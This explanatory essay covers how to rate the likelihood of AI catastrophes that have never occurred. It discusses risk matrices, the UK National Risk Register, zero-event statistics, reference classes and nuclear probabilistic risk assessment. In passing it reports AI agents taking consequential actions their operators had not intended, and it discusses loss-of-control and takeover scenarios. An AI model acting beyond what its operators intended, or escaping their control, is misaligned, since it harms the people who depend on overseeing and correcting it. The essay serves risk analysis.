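# Rating the likelihood of AI catastrophes that have never happened

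## Why does a scale built from past events fail for one that has never happened?

Organisations rate risks to decide which ones deserve money and attention first. Most use a likelihood scale, an ordered set of bands that each cover a range of probability or frequency, and they usually pick the band by looking at how often similar events have happened. This works for floods, factory fires and burglaries, but it works badly for the catastrophes that some experts fear from artificial intelligence (AI), such as a pandemic that someone engineers with an AI model's help, or a powerful system that its operators can no longer control. These are unprecedented outcomes, meaning that nothing of their kind and size has ever happened, so their observed frequency is zero.

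Regulators still need a way to decide how much of such a risk to accept. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report on AI safety by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in regulation, the first of which is the need to define the harms and the acceptable risks.

### Likelihood, severity and the risk matrix

Safety specialists distinguish between "hazard" and "risk", which everyday speech treats as the same. *Is there value in a 'one size fits all' approach to risk* (Nicholls and Carroll, 2017) explains that a hazard is something that could cause harm, while risk is the chance that it will harm someone or something of value. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares two international standards that define risk differently. ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's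 objectives, including gains, and ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines it as the probability and severity of harm to people. The paper prefers the Guide 51 definition for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, because protecting life comes first there. It also notes that existing AI standards mainly address narrow systems built for one task.

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. An assessor picks a band on each, and the cell where they meet gives the rating, often as a colour. A common layout has five bands on each side. Organisations use the grid to rank risks and to decide whether a given risk is tolerable. Nicholls and Carroll, both safety consultants, observe that teams usually settle the severity band quickly and then argue at length over the likelihood band.

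### The severity scale for AI harm

One severity scale for AI harms extends far beyond anything on record. Mylius created it in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025) to rate cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI failures. Its ten categories of harm come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington. Saeri, Graham and colleagues used a version of the scale in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) to question 272 experts about 24 AI risks. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, publishes the thresholds, and those for physical harm and financial loss are as follows.

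| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more |

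The other categories, such as privacy and democratic norms, are described in words. For an event that causes several types of harm, the experts had to use the highest level that any one type reached.

A loss of $50 billion falls in a gap between levels 4 and 5 of the scale. Level 5 includes both a disaster that kills two million people and human extinction. Saeri and colleagues also doubt that the thresholds match across categories, and suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might compare better with 100 million deaths than with one million. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which has since added three categories, applies the scale only to single incidents, so it does not rate harm that builds up over many events, such as the displacement of workers.

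People can define a level of harm that nobody has seen. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, describe how a flawed trading algorithm cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in an hour. That is a level 4 loss, and level 5 begins at more than two hundred times as much. An assessor can compare the two amounts with simple arithmetic, but cannot calculate the chance of a level 5 loss that way.

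### The likelihood bands of the UK register

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. It contains 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026) sets out the register's five-band likelihood scale and two assessment periods. Officials rate accidents and natural hazards over the next five years, but rate malicious acts, such as cyber attacks, over two years because malicious threats change faster.

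The percentage in each band is the chance that the event happens at least once in the period. The event is a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a severe but plausible version of the risk, chosen by planners. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for the 2023 edition, each band stands for a likelihood about five times that of the band below, and the top band starts as low as 25% because every risk in the assessment is fairly unlikely.

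The bands are harder to compare than they look because they cover different periods. If the chance is the same every year, a probability *P* over *T* years corresponds to an annual probability of 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*T*). The table below applies that formula to the official bands. The verbal labels come from Staffordshire Prepared's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026), a county register that uses the same percentages.

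| Score | Label | Chance over the period | Per year, five-year risks | Per year, two-year risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very low | Under 0.2% | Under 0.04% | Under 0.1% |
| 2 | Low | 0.2–1% | 0.04–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% |
| 3 | Medium | 1–5% | 0.2–1% | 0.5–2.5% |
| 4 | High | 5–25% | 1–5.6% | 2.5–13.4% |
| 5 | Very high | Over 25% | Over 5.6% | Over 13.4% |

A flood and a cyber attack with the same score can therefore differ in annual likelihood by a factor of about two and a half. The bottom row, "very low", matters most for catastrophes. For a five-year risk, it covers anything less likely than about once in 2,500 years. It has no lower limit, so a one-in-a-thousand chance over five years gets the same rating as a one-in-a-billion chance.

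The register's top impact score is also called "catastrophic", but it differs from level 5 on the AI scale. It measures harm to the UK across seven dimensions, from human welfare to international order.

### Bands of probability and bands of experience

The definition of "1–5%" does not refer to the past. An event that has never happened can have a 3% chance, and the register's 2026 matrix includes one such event, a nuclear miscalculation between states other than the UK and its allies. The Cabinet Office's method for malicious risks does not depend on counting earlier attacks. Assessors weigh an attacker's intent against the attacker's capability and the target's vulnerability, then turn the result into a percentage.

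Other scales define their bands by past experience. Dover District Council's *Risk Rating Matrix* has six likelihood bands, scored from 1 to 10. The top five all require that the event has happened before. The lowest, "very unlikely", covers an event that "has never happened before" and that nobody has reason to expect on this occasion. No band covers an event that has never happened but that people do have reasons to expect, which is how those who worry about an AI catastrophe see it. The process industries often use similar scales. In the hazard studies that Nicholls and Carroll describe, the frequency categories can depend on whether anyone has seen the event at the site or anywhere in the industry.

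Some organisations mix the two approaches. The University of Massachusetts' *FY 26 Likelihood Rating Scale* (2023) lets staff choose a band by a phrase, a probability or a rate of occurrence, so that "high" means almost certain, more than 75%, or more than twice a year. An outcome that has never happened has no rate of occurrence, so staff can rate it only by phrase or probability. The university calls anything up to 25% "negligible", while the UK register calls 5–25% "high", so a label is hard to interpret without its percentages.

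Like Dover's scale, a scale with probability bands becomes frequency-based in practice when assessors fill it in from records of similar events. Dover's scale has no suitable band for an unprecedented outcome. The UK scale does, but assessors lack the data to choose it.

### Left out, rated lowest or guessed

Assessors who reach this point tend to do one of three things, and the simplest is to leave the outcome off the scale. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next edition of the register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the Cabinet Office that the register treats AI as a "chronic" risk, a long-term challenge rather than a sudden emergency. He added that the science department has a separate AI risk register that does include loss-of-control scenarios, but he gave no likelihood for them.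 The guide to the July 2026 edition still lists AI as a chronic risk.

The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* justifies the split by arguing that probabilistic assessment is less effective for systemic, enduring problems. It uses scenarios, workshops and maps of how risks interact instead. That is reasonable for the slow effects of AI on jobs or public debate. But a sudden loss of control over a powerful system would look much more like an acute emergency, and under this arrangement it is left off the public matrix, where readers could compare it with pandemics and power failures.

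Past events also shape the list of acute risks. The 2026 edition added entries for "digital resilience failure", after the global IT outage of July 2024, and for a cyber attack on water infrastructure, after reported attacks on water companies and utilities. Learning from real events is sensible, but it means that a risk enters the register more easily once it has happened somewhere.

Another common result is that an event with no precedent gets the lowest likelihood band by default. In Dover's matrix, the assessor multiplies the likelihood score by a severity score of up to 10. An accident that would kill several people scores 10 for severity. If it has never happened and nobody expects it, it scores 1 for likelihood, and the product of 10 falls in the range that the council calls acceptable. If the same accident has happened once somewhere, but there is still no reason to expect it this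 time, the likelihood score becomes 2 and the product 20, which is a medium risk that staff should try to reduce. This rule may do little damage when a council is planning a public event. For a technology only a few years old, the absence of a precedent is weak evidence for a rating that means "less than once in 2,500 years".

The remaining option is a guess that nobody writes down. Murphy and Matthews find that companies' AI risk assessments rely heavily on subjective scores for likelihood and impact, and they give reasons to expect those scores to be too low. People tend to be optimistic, they anchor on the first number mentioned, and a high rating may delay a product. Murphy and Matthews propose replacing the single question "how likely is it?" with observable factors, 64 in all across likelihood and impact. This should make ordinary assessments easier to check. But several of the likelihood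 factors are counts of past problems, such as the frequency of security incidents or earlier cases of bias, and those counts are zero for something that has never occurred.

Ordinary hazard studies also involve guessing. Nicholls and Carroll describe the frequency category in such a study as "no more than an educated guess". A guess is more useful when its reasons are recorded, because a later reader can't check a bare "2 out of 5" in a company spreadsheet. The Cabinet Office's method gives every likelihood score a confidence rating, which reflects the quality of the evidence and the assumptions behind the score. It also shows the uncertainty as a line through the dot on the matrix.

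### Probabilities from incident news

One response to subjective scoring is to compute probabilities from reported incidents. Fumagalli, Nicoletti and colleagues (2026) describe a prototype that does this in *News-Informed Probabilistic Models for AI Risk Analysis*. They took news reports from the OECD's incident archive and used a small language model to extract the AI system involved, its purpose, who deployed it, the hazard, and who was vulnerable. They chose the model by testing three candidates against 100 reports they had labelled by hand. A script then turned the extracted facts into a program in ProbLog, a logic language in which each statement can carry a probability.

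The program calculates the probability linking a "source" to a "target", such as one hazard to another, by dividing the number of times the two appear together by the total number of times the source appears. It does something similar for the four risk levels of the EU's AI Act. For facial recognition systems, the prototype returned 0.333 for "unacceptable", 0.167 for "high", 0.167 for "limited" and 0.333 for "minimal". Six classified reports, split two, one, one and two, would be enough to produce those figures. The program also flags any system whose "unacceptable" share reaches 0.3, so it flags facial recognition.

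These numbers measure something narrower than the word "probability" suggests. The 0.333 is the share of reported cases involving facial recognition that fall in the top legal category. It is not the chance that a given system will cause harm next year, because the calculation doesn't include how many such systems are in use or for how long. An analyst can still use the method to see which hazards tend to appear together, which purposes recur in high-risk cases, or which groups the reports most often describe as exposed.

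A scale built from past events cannot rate an event that no report describes, because the event's count is zero and the program gets no statement about it. Fumagalli and colleagues acknowledge that a small or biased set of reports would distort the results, and they propose adding material written by experts. An expert could presumably describe a hypothetical catastrophe, and the program would assign it a number. But that number would depend on how many such texts the experts had written, which has no bearing on how likely the catastrophe is.

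### Three kinds of "never happened"

So far "unprecedented" has covered several different situations, and the past is more helpful in some of them than in others.

Sometimes the new event is a larger version of a familiar one. The sun's activity often affects the Earth and mostly does no tangible damage, but the National Audit Office warns that a severe episode could disrupt air travel for weeks and cut power in places. In 2025, the government put the chance of severe space weather within five years at 5–25%. An analyst can start with records of smaller events, study how quickly frequency falls as size rises, and extend the curve. This assumes that the pattern continues, an assumption that becomes less reliable the further the curve runs past the data. A cyber attack that used AI and caused $100 billion of damage would be this type of event.

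Other events are new combinations of known parts. Power cuts, water failures and telephone outages all have long records. In a total failure of the national grid they would happen together, in what the UK government's guide calls a "domino effect". We can't work out the chance of the combination from the separate records, because one failure makes the next more likely. Multiplying the individual frequencies as if they were independent would give far too low a figure. An attack with an engineered disease, in which AI supplied the expertise the attackers lacked, would also combine parts that already exist separately, namely outbreaks, malicious groups and AI advice on biology.

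The hardest events to rate are those with no agreed reference class, the set of past cases similar enough to supply a base rate. A new kind of event can still have one. "Disease X", the World Health Organization's name for a future pandemic from an unknown pathogen, is new by definition, but it can be compared with earlier pandemics, and the UK register puts its likelihood at 5–25%. Loss of control over AI has no such obvious comparison. One analyst might class it with software failures, which are frequent and rarely kill many people. Another might choose industrial disasters, the arrival of earlier powerful technologies, or the history of stronger groups displacing weaker ones. These choices lead to very different base rates, and there is no accepted test for picking among them. The House of Lords Library notes that experts have described theoretical pathways to loss of control, but that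 its likelihood and impact remain uncertain.

The boundaries between the three are not sharp, and people disagree about where a given AI scenario belongs. Someone who sees loss of control as an unusually bad software failure will think the existing record is informative, while someone who expects future systems to differ in kind from present ones will think it is nearly irrelevant. Much of the disagreement about likelihood comes from this difference.

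### When the technology keeps changing

Even a long and accurate record of AI incidents would also be a weak guide to future ones, because past frequencies are a good guide only if the process that produced the events stays roughly the same, and AI systems change quickly. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that, in tests by the government's AI Security Institute, the length of the cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most recent models were well above that trend. At that rate, the length grows about five times in a year and 28 times in two years. The register assesses the likelihood of a cyber attack over two years, so by the end of that period the record would describe systems far weaker than the ones in use.

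Risks change in other fields too. According to the UK register, extreme heat is expected to become more common as the climate warms, so old temperature records are a poor guide if taken at face value. Climate scientists can correct those records with physical models, but no comparable model converts a 28-fold increase in task length into a change in the probability of a disaster.

Future systems might be safer than the record implies because of better safeguards, or more dangerous because they are more widely used and more independent. Narayan also told Parliament about several cases over the summer of 2026 in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks largely unsupervised, took consequential actions their operators had not intended. An assessor using incident data up to the end of 2025 would have counted none of them.

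## What does a record of zero catastrophes show?

A record of zero AI catastrophes rules out very high rates, because if they happened every month, there would have been some by now. How much more it rules out is a standard question in statistics. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) discuss events that could happen but have not yet appeared in the data in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. Their examples include a surgeon with a perfect record and an airline that has never had a fatal accident, though its risk is clearly not zero.

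### The rule of three

The simplest method puts an upper limit on the rate of catastrophes. Suppose catastrophes happen independently at a constant average rate of λ per year. The chance of seeing none in *T* years is then e^(−λ*T*), which falls as the rate rises. Setting e^(−λ*T*) = 0.05 gives the rate at which a record of zero would have had only a 5% chance, λ = 2.996/*T*, or about 3/*T*. This is the 95% upper bound on the rate, known as the "rule of three".

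Doctors use the same rule with patients in place of years. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) states that if *n* patients have had an operation without a certain complication, and *n* is above 30, the risk of that complication could be as high as 3/*n*. Winkler and colleagues consider a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the upper bound on the risk is 1.8%. The old agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients, so on this evidence alone, the new one could cause them twelve times as often.

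The bound is a worst case, and it misleads people who treat it as a best estimate. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, suggest 2/(5*n*) when a single figure is needed. They imagine a hospital that changes how it treats sepsis and then sees no preventable deaths among 50 patients. The national rate is 1%. The rule of three gives a risk of up to 6%, so the hospital has not shown any improvement. Their formula gives 0.8%, which looks slightly better than the national rate.

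Drug regulators already use the rule of three to rate the frequency of side effects that were not seen in trials. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a company may learn of a side effect only after a drug goes on sale, when none of the trial patients had it. Under regulatory guidance, the company then assigns a frequency category using 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of trial patients, rather than the number of reports it has received. This can overstate the risk, and the same side effect can look more common simply because the company tested fewer people.

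### Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys prior

An assessor who needs a probability rather than a limit can use Bayesian statistics. The assessor assigns weights to the possible rates before looking at the data, which is called a "prior", and then adjusts those weights to fit what happened. Laplace's rule of succession, a well-known example, puts the chance of an event in the next trial at (*S* + 1)/(*N* + 2) after *S* events in *N* trials. With no events, the chance is 1/(*N* + 2), which is small for a long record but never zero.

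The rule runs into trouble when there are no natural trials, only time passing. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, illustrate this with two seismologists who have seen no earthquakes in a decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and finds a 67% chance that the next decade will also be quiet. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 52%. With ever shorter periods the answer approaches 50%. Sevilla and Erdil recommend using that limit, which no longer depends on the unit of time. After *T* quiet years, the chance of at least one event in the next *t* years is

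*t* / (*T* + *t*).

The same formula follows from giving every possible rate equal weight at the start. After *T* years without an event, the weight on a rate λ becomes *T*e^(−λ*T*). At that rate, the chance of no event in the next *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). Averaging this chance over the weights gives *T*/(*T* + *t*), so the chance of at least one event is *t*/(*T* + *t*).

Instead of weighting all rates equally, an assessor can use the Jeffreys prior, which weights each rate λ in proportion to 1/√λ and so favours low rates. Its advantage is that the answer is the same whether the calculation uses the rate of events or the average gap between them. Under this prior, the chance of at least one event is 1 − √(*T*/(*T* + *t*)).

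After four years without a catastrophe, roughly the time since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Laplace's rule gives a 5/9 chance, or 56%, of at least one in the next five years. The Jeffreys prior gives 1 − √(4/9), or 33%. Both fall in the UK register's top band, which starts at 25%. The table also shows how many years without a catastrophe each method would need to put the five-year chance in the register's lowest band, below 0.2%.

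| Method | Chance in the next five years, after four quiet years | Quiet years needed to get below 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three (upper bound) | 98% | About 7,500 |
| Laplace's rule, continuous form | 56% | About 2,500 |
| Jeffreys prior | 33% | About 1,250 |

Four years without an AI catastrophe therefore do not alone justify a rating of "very low". An assessor may have good reasons for that rating, but they have to come from something other than the record.

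### How far the prior decides the answer

The figures of 33% and 56% depend on the choice of prior, so it would be just as wrong to treat either as the true chance. Both priors belong to a family in which the weight on each rate is proportional to λ^(*a* − 1) and the chance of at least one event is 1 − (*T*/(*T* + *t*))^*a*. The number *a* works like a count of imaginary events added to the record. Laplace's rule adds one and the Jeffreys prior adds half of one. Smaller values are just as valid mathematically, and depending on the value chosen, the same four quiet years can put the chance in any band on the UK scale.

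| Imaginary events added (*a*) | Chance in the next five years | UK band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Laplace) | 56% | Very high |
| 0.5 (Jeffreys) | 33% | Very high |
| 0.1 | 7.8% | High |
| 0.05 | 4.0% | Medium |
| 0.01 | 0.8% | Low |
| 0.002 | 0.16% | Very low |

These differences would fade with plenty of data, because real events would outnumber the imaginary ones, but they remain when there is none. Winkler and colleagues find the same in the contrast agent example, where several priors that statisticians regard as neutral give very different answers when the count is zero. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their formula does badly when there is reason to expect a long wait and the observation period has been short, which is how many people would describe AI catastrophe.

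All the priors in the table also imply that the event is certain to happen eventually, since the chance that it still hasn't happened shrinks towards zero as *t* grows. Someone who thinks a catastrophe may be impossible has to put some weight on a rate of exactly zero, and that weight again comes from outside the record.

Winkler and colleagues recommend basing the prior on existing knowledge. For the contrast agent, they start from the old agent's risk of 0.15% and assume a 95% chance that the new one's risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the estimated risk for the next patient is 0.022%, with an upper bound of 0.11%. That bound is about one-sixteenth of what the rule of three gives. Most of the difference comes from the old agent's long record, and AI has no predecessor with such a record.

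They also show that a cautious estimate of an error rate can lead people to underestimate a risk. One of them had a newborn daughter, Casey, who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives and no earlier positives. Using the rule of three for the false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that Casey was ill, while a prior based on medical advice gave 5.3%. The "conservative" bound had overstated how often the test was wrong, which made illness look less likely.

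### Years that are not alike

The formulas treat every year as the same. If people use AI more each year, and for riskier work, the early years without a catastrophe are weaker evidence about later ones. Suppose exposure doubles annually while the risk per unit of use stays constant. The first four years then contain 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units of exposure, and the next five contain 496. Laplace's rule gives 496/511, or 97%, and the Jeffreys prior gives 83%. If better safeguards halved the risk per unit every year, they would cancel the growth in exposure, and the original figures would hold. The record does not show which assumption about risk is closer to the truth.

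It is also unclear when to start counting. Starting from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name gives 70 years without a catastrophe, and the five-year chance falls to 6.7% under Laplace's rule and 3.4% under the Jeffreys prior. This lowers the rating by one or two bands without any new evidence about present systems. For most of those 70 years, AI could not have caused a catastrophe, so they provide little evidence about systems that might.

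Past rates can overstate or understate current risk because conditions change. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) gives two examples from biology. Laboratory safety standards have generally risen, so old accident rates may be too high for today's laboratories. But megacities, global travel and factory farming may make a catastrophic pandemic more likely now than in the past.

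Developers can avoid part of the problem by counting tests instead of years. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) presents a method that uses a system's observed outputs to calculate an upper bound on the chance that the next one contains a new kind of failure. The bound is valid no matter when the developer stops testing. The paper also tests the method on synthetic data and on records of coding agents at work. Because tests are far more numerous than years, the bounds can be much tighter, but each applies to only one output. If a million tests produced no failure of a given type, the rule of three would allow a rate of up to three per million, or 3,000 failures a day for a system that produces a billion outputs daily. A catastrophe may also require a combination of many outputs, several systems and some human decisions that never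 arises in the tests.

A count also needs a clear description of what it counts. *Dark Speculation* (2025) points out that ordinary risk estimates assume that the harmful events are known and observable, and that established models describe their frequency and severity. Doctors know to watch for liver damage from a new drug, but some of the harms from frontier AI may be ones that nobody has imagined, so nobody is tracking whether they have happened.

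### Events that leave nobody to count them

Some catastrophes could never appear in our records, because if they had happened we would not be here. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that observed frequencies therefore systematically underestimate events that destroy observers. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) works through the earlier paper's main example, a supervolcano that has a 50% chance of erupting in each period. Each eruption has only a 10% chance of leaving survivors. In any one period, the chance of an eruption with survivors is 5%, and the chance that anyone is alive afterwards, whether or not the volcano erupts, is 55%. People looking back over a long history would therefore expect to find an eruption in one period out of eleven, while the true rate is 5.5 times that.

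Thomas accepts the arithmetic but denies that it justifies raising the estimate. The survivors also know that they have survived for a long time, which is strong evidence that eruptions are less frequent. The chance of lasting 20 periods is about 6 in a million if the eruption rate is 50%, but about 18% if the rate is one in eleven. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel, so the observed frequency is a fair guide.

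To test whether the observer's own survival matters, Thomas imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history and would have been alive to see it end. The Martian and an observer on Earth have the same evidence about eruptions, so he thinks they should reach the same estimate. He recognises that the argument is weakest on how people should reason when the event also affects how many observers exist. He holds that they should still trust the known chances, but philosophers who treat their own existence as separate evidence may disagree.

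This dispute matters less for rating AI than it seems to, because it concerns events that would leave few or no survivors. A disaster that killed two million people would be at the top of the AI severity scale and would leave billions of witnesses. The supposed bias also builds up over long histories like the geological record, while the record for capable AI systems covers only a few years.

### From small events to very large ones

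Small AI incidents have happened many times, so an analyst could try to estimate the likelihood of large ones by extending the trend. This method works well for asteroids, as the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor explain in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls as impact energy rises. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Impacts are also purely physical and work the same way at every size.

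For other hazards, the answer depends on the shape of the distribution's tail, the part beyond the data. Beard and colleagues report that researchers have assumed a power law for deaths from biological attacks and for solar flares, but an exponential distribution for deaths from influenza pandemics. In a power law, frequency falls by the same factor each time size is multiplied by ten. An exponential distribution makes very large events almost impossible, because frequency falls by the same factor each time size increases by a fixed amount.

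A type of accident might kill at least 100 people once a year and at least 1,000 people once a decade. A power law and an exponential curve can both fit those two points. The power law predicts an accident that kills at least a million people once every 10,000 years, while the exponential curve puts the annual chance at less than one in 10^1000. Even an analyst who is sure of the power law has to estimate its slope. If frequency falls by a factor of 6.3 for each tenfold increase in size, instead of 10, the prediction becomes once in 2,500 years. With a factor of 16, it becomes once in 40,000. Beard and colleagues quote a researcher who described severe geomagnetic storms as "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

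AI may be an even harder case, because the process could change with size. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) models systems that jump to a new state when some underlying quantity crosses a threshold. It describes conditions in which the chance of such a jump closely matches the chance of extreme damage. The model uses no data on real AI catastrophes, but if real systems behave this way, incidents below the threshold would be a poor guide to what happens above it.

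### How often large catastrophes happen

Another approach is to borrow a base rate from a reference class, and the broadest candidate is all human catastrophes. Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters contain 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade. That is a rate of about 2% per year, or roughly 10% over five years. For events that killed at least 10%, the rate is about 0.2% per year, or roughly 1% over five years.

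One per cent of today's population is about 80 million people, so harm far above the level 5 threshold has several precedents, though none caused by AI. Wars, famines and epidemics caused the deaths, and no new technology has caused such an event on its own, which is a reason to start with a low figure for AI. But AI systems can copy themselves, as viruses do, and act in coordinated groups, as armies do. The historical rates suggest a scale for the total risk, but an assessor still has to decide how much AI adds to it.

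In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff looks for reference classes that fit AI more closely. The paper considers the effects over fifty years of superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that exceeds human ability across the board. Some classes give a chance of human extinction, and others give the share of humanity's resources that such a system might come to control, which Freitas-Groff calls "takeover".

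| Reference class | What it measures | Range | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly intelligent or invasive species | Share of other species driven extinct | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Other proposed extinction threats, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0–0.056% | 0.005% |
| Past inventions that seemed threatening | Chance of human extinction | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| AI systems so far | Chance of killing 8 billion people | 0–0.1% | 0.07% |
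| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Near 0–58.5% | 2.3% |
| Newly intelligent species | Share of resources taken | Near 0–50% | 6.0% |
| Governments and companies | Share of resources controlled | 4.7–50% | 20% |
| Past major inventions | Chance of transforming society | 1.3–17.8% | 13.7% |

Freitas-Groff combines the classes in different ways and gets a chance of extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages from 0.03% to 4%. For takeover, the range is 5% to 60%, with averages of 16% to 26%. The takeover figures are mostly expected shares of resources, and a 20% share is not the same as a 20% chance of losing everything, so they cannot be used directly as likelihood ratings. Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and asks readers not to treat it as final.

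Small choices about what to include in a reference class can matter as much as the choice between classes. About half of all megafauna species, the largest animals, died out soon after humans arrived, so a class containing only humans gives a figure of 50%. With the same evidence, the average falls to 6.25% if the class contains all eight species of great ape, seven of which drove nothing to extinction, and to 0.11% if it contains some 450 species of primate.

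The estimate from past inventions also has the zero-event problem, because no invention has wiped out humanity. Freitas-Groff therefore uses the Jeffreys prior for yes-or-no trials, which gives the next invention a 0.5/(*n* + 1) chance of wiping out humanity after *n* inventions that did not. A list of 81 inventions that once seemed threatening gives 0.6%, and a list of seven gives about 6%. The result depends on the prior and on how many inventions people remember as frightening.

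### Whether a weak reference class is better than none

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that no suitable class of past events exists for human extinction caused by AI. They see suitability as a matter of degree. Past results are an excellent guide to a coin toss. In car insurance, different data might change an estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Political events are harder to classify, though the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has argued that even a Greek exit from the euro, which had no precedent, could count as a failed negotiation or a withdrawal from an international agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor consider extinction caused by AI much harder still. They argue that animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents provide no evidence about the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

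They object to using such numbers in public policy, but not to forecasting as research. A government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification, and an estimate based on an arbitrary comparison doesn't provide one. They argue separately against relying on forecasters' judgement.

Freitas-Groff answers a related complaint, that the method turns into "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps citing its favourite comparison. The reply is that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that the spread of results shows which assumptions lead to which conclusions. For example, anyone who expects a high chance of extinction has to rely on the human effect on other species, and can then explain why AI resembles early humans more than it resembles an asteroid. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argues that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident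 that restrictions are unnecessary either.

The UK register's bands give a rough measure of how far such weak evidence can narrow an estimate. Spread evenly over fifty years, a chance of extinction between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 becomes a five-year chance between 0.001% and 1.8%. That range would exclude the top two bands, including the one that Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys prior both gave after four years without a catastrophe, but leave "very low", "low" and "medium" open. Lesser catastrophes would be more likely than extinction, and an even spread is hard to defend for a technology that is changing this fast.

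## How did nuclear engineers estimate accidents before they happened?

In the early 1970s, about 50 commercial nuclear plants were running in the United States, and no reactor of their type had ever melted its fuel. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated in 1957 that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated nuclear power, polled experts on the likelihood and settled on roughly one in a million per reactor per year. This was still the government's only estimate in the early 1970s, and the Commission admitted that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would.

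In 1972 the commission asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to calculate the risk instead. His team spent three years and about $4 million on the *Reactor Safety Study*, often called WASH-1400 after its report number. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had by then taken over as regulator, published it in 1975. The study's method, now known as probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), estimates the probability of a rare accident by combining the probabilities of the smaller events that would lead to it.

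Engineers could not have learned much from the operating record alone. Reactors of the relevant type had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). By the rule of three, 200 reactor-years without a meltdown are compatible with a risk of up to 1.5% per reactor per year. Including military reactors raised the total to almost 2,000 reactor-years and lowered the limit to 0.15%. At a risk of 0.15%, the 100 plants that the team expected by 1980 would still have a meltdown about every seven years.

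### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a break in a cooling pipe, and follows what could happen next. The analyst lists the safety systems that should respond, in the order they act. At each system, the tree splits into a branch for success and a branch for failure. Each path from the first event to a final outcome is an accident sequence. To get its frequency, the analyst multiplies the frequency of the first event by the probability of each success or failure along the path.

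Rasmussen's team illustrated this with a large pipe break and four systems: electric power, emergency cooling, the removal of radioactive material from the air, and the containment building. Each system can work or fail, which gives 16 paths, but many make no physical sense. For example, nothing else works without electric power, so the tree needs no further branches after a power failure. Across the study, such reasoning cut about 130,000 possible sequences to about 650. The team then dropped those that were much less likely than others with the same result, which left 78.

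The event tree needs a failure probability for each system, but whole safety systems usually fail too rarely for engineers to calculate one from records. Engineers estimate it with a fault tree, which starts from the failure of a system and traces its causes back to events that do have a record, such as pump and valve failures, maintenance errors and operators' mistakes. An "or" gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and an "and" gate joins causes that must all occur.

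A plant's safety equipment, for instance, needs alternating current to run and direct current to control it. Losing either disables the equipment, so the analyst joins the two failures with an "or" gate. If each failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance, the chance of losing the equipment is about 2 in 1,000. The alternating current can come from the public grid or the plant's diesel generators. It is lost only if both fail, so the analyst joins those failures with an "and" gate and multiplies their probabilities if they are independent.

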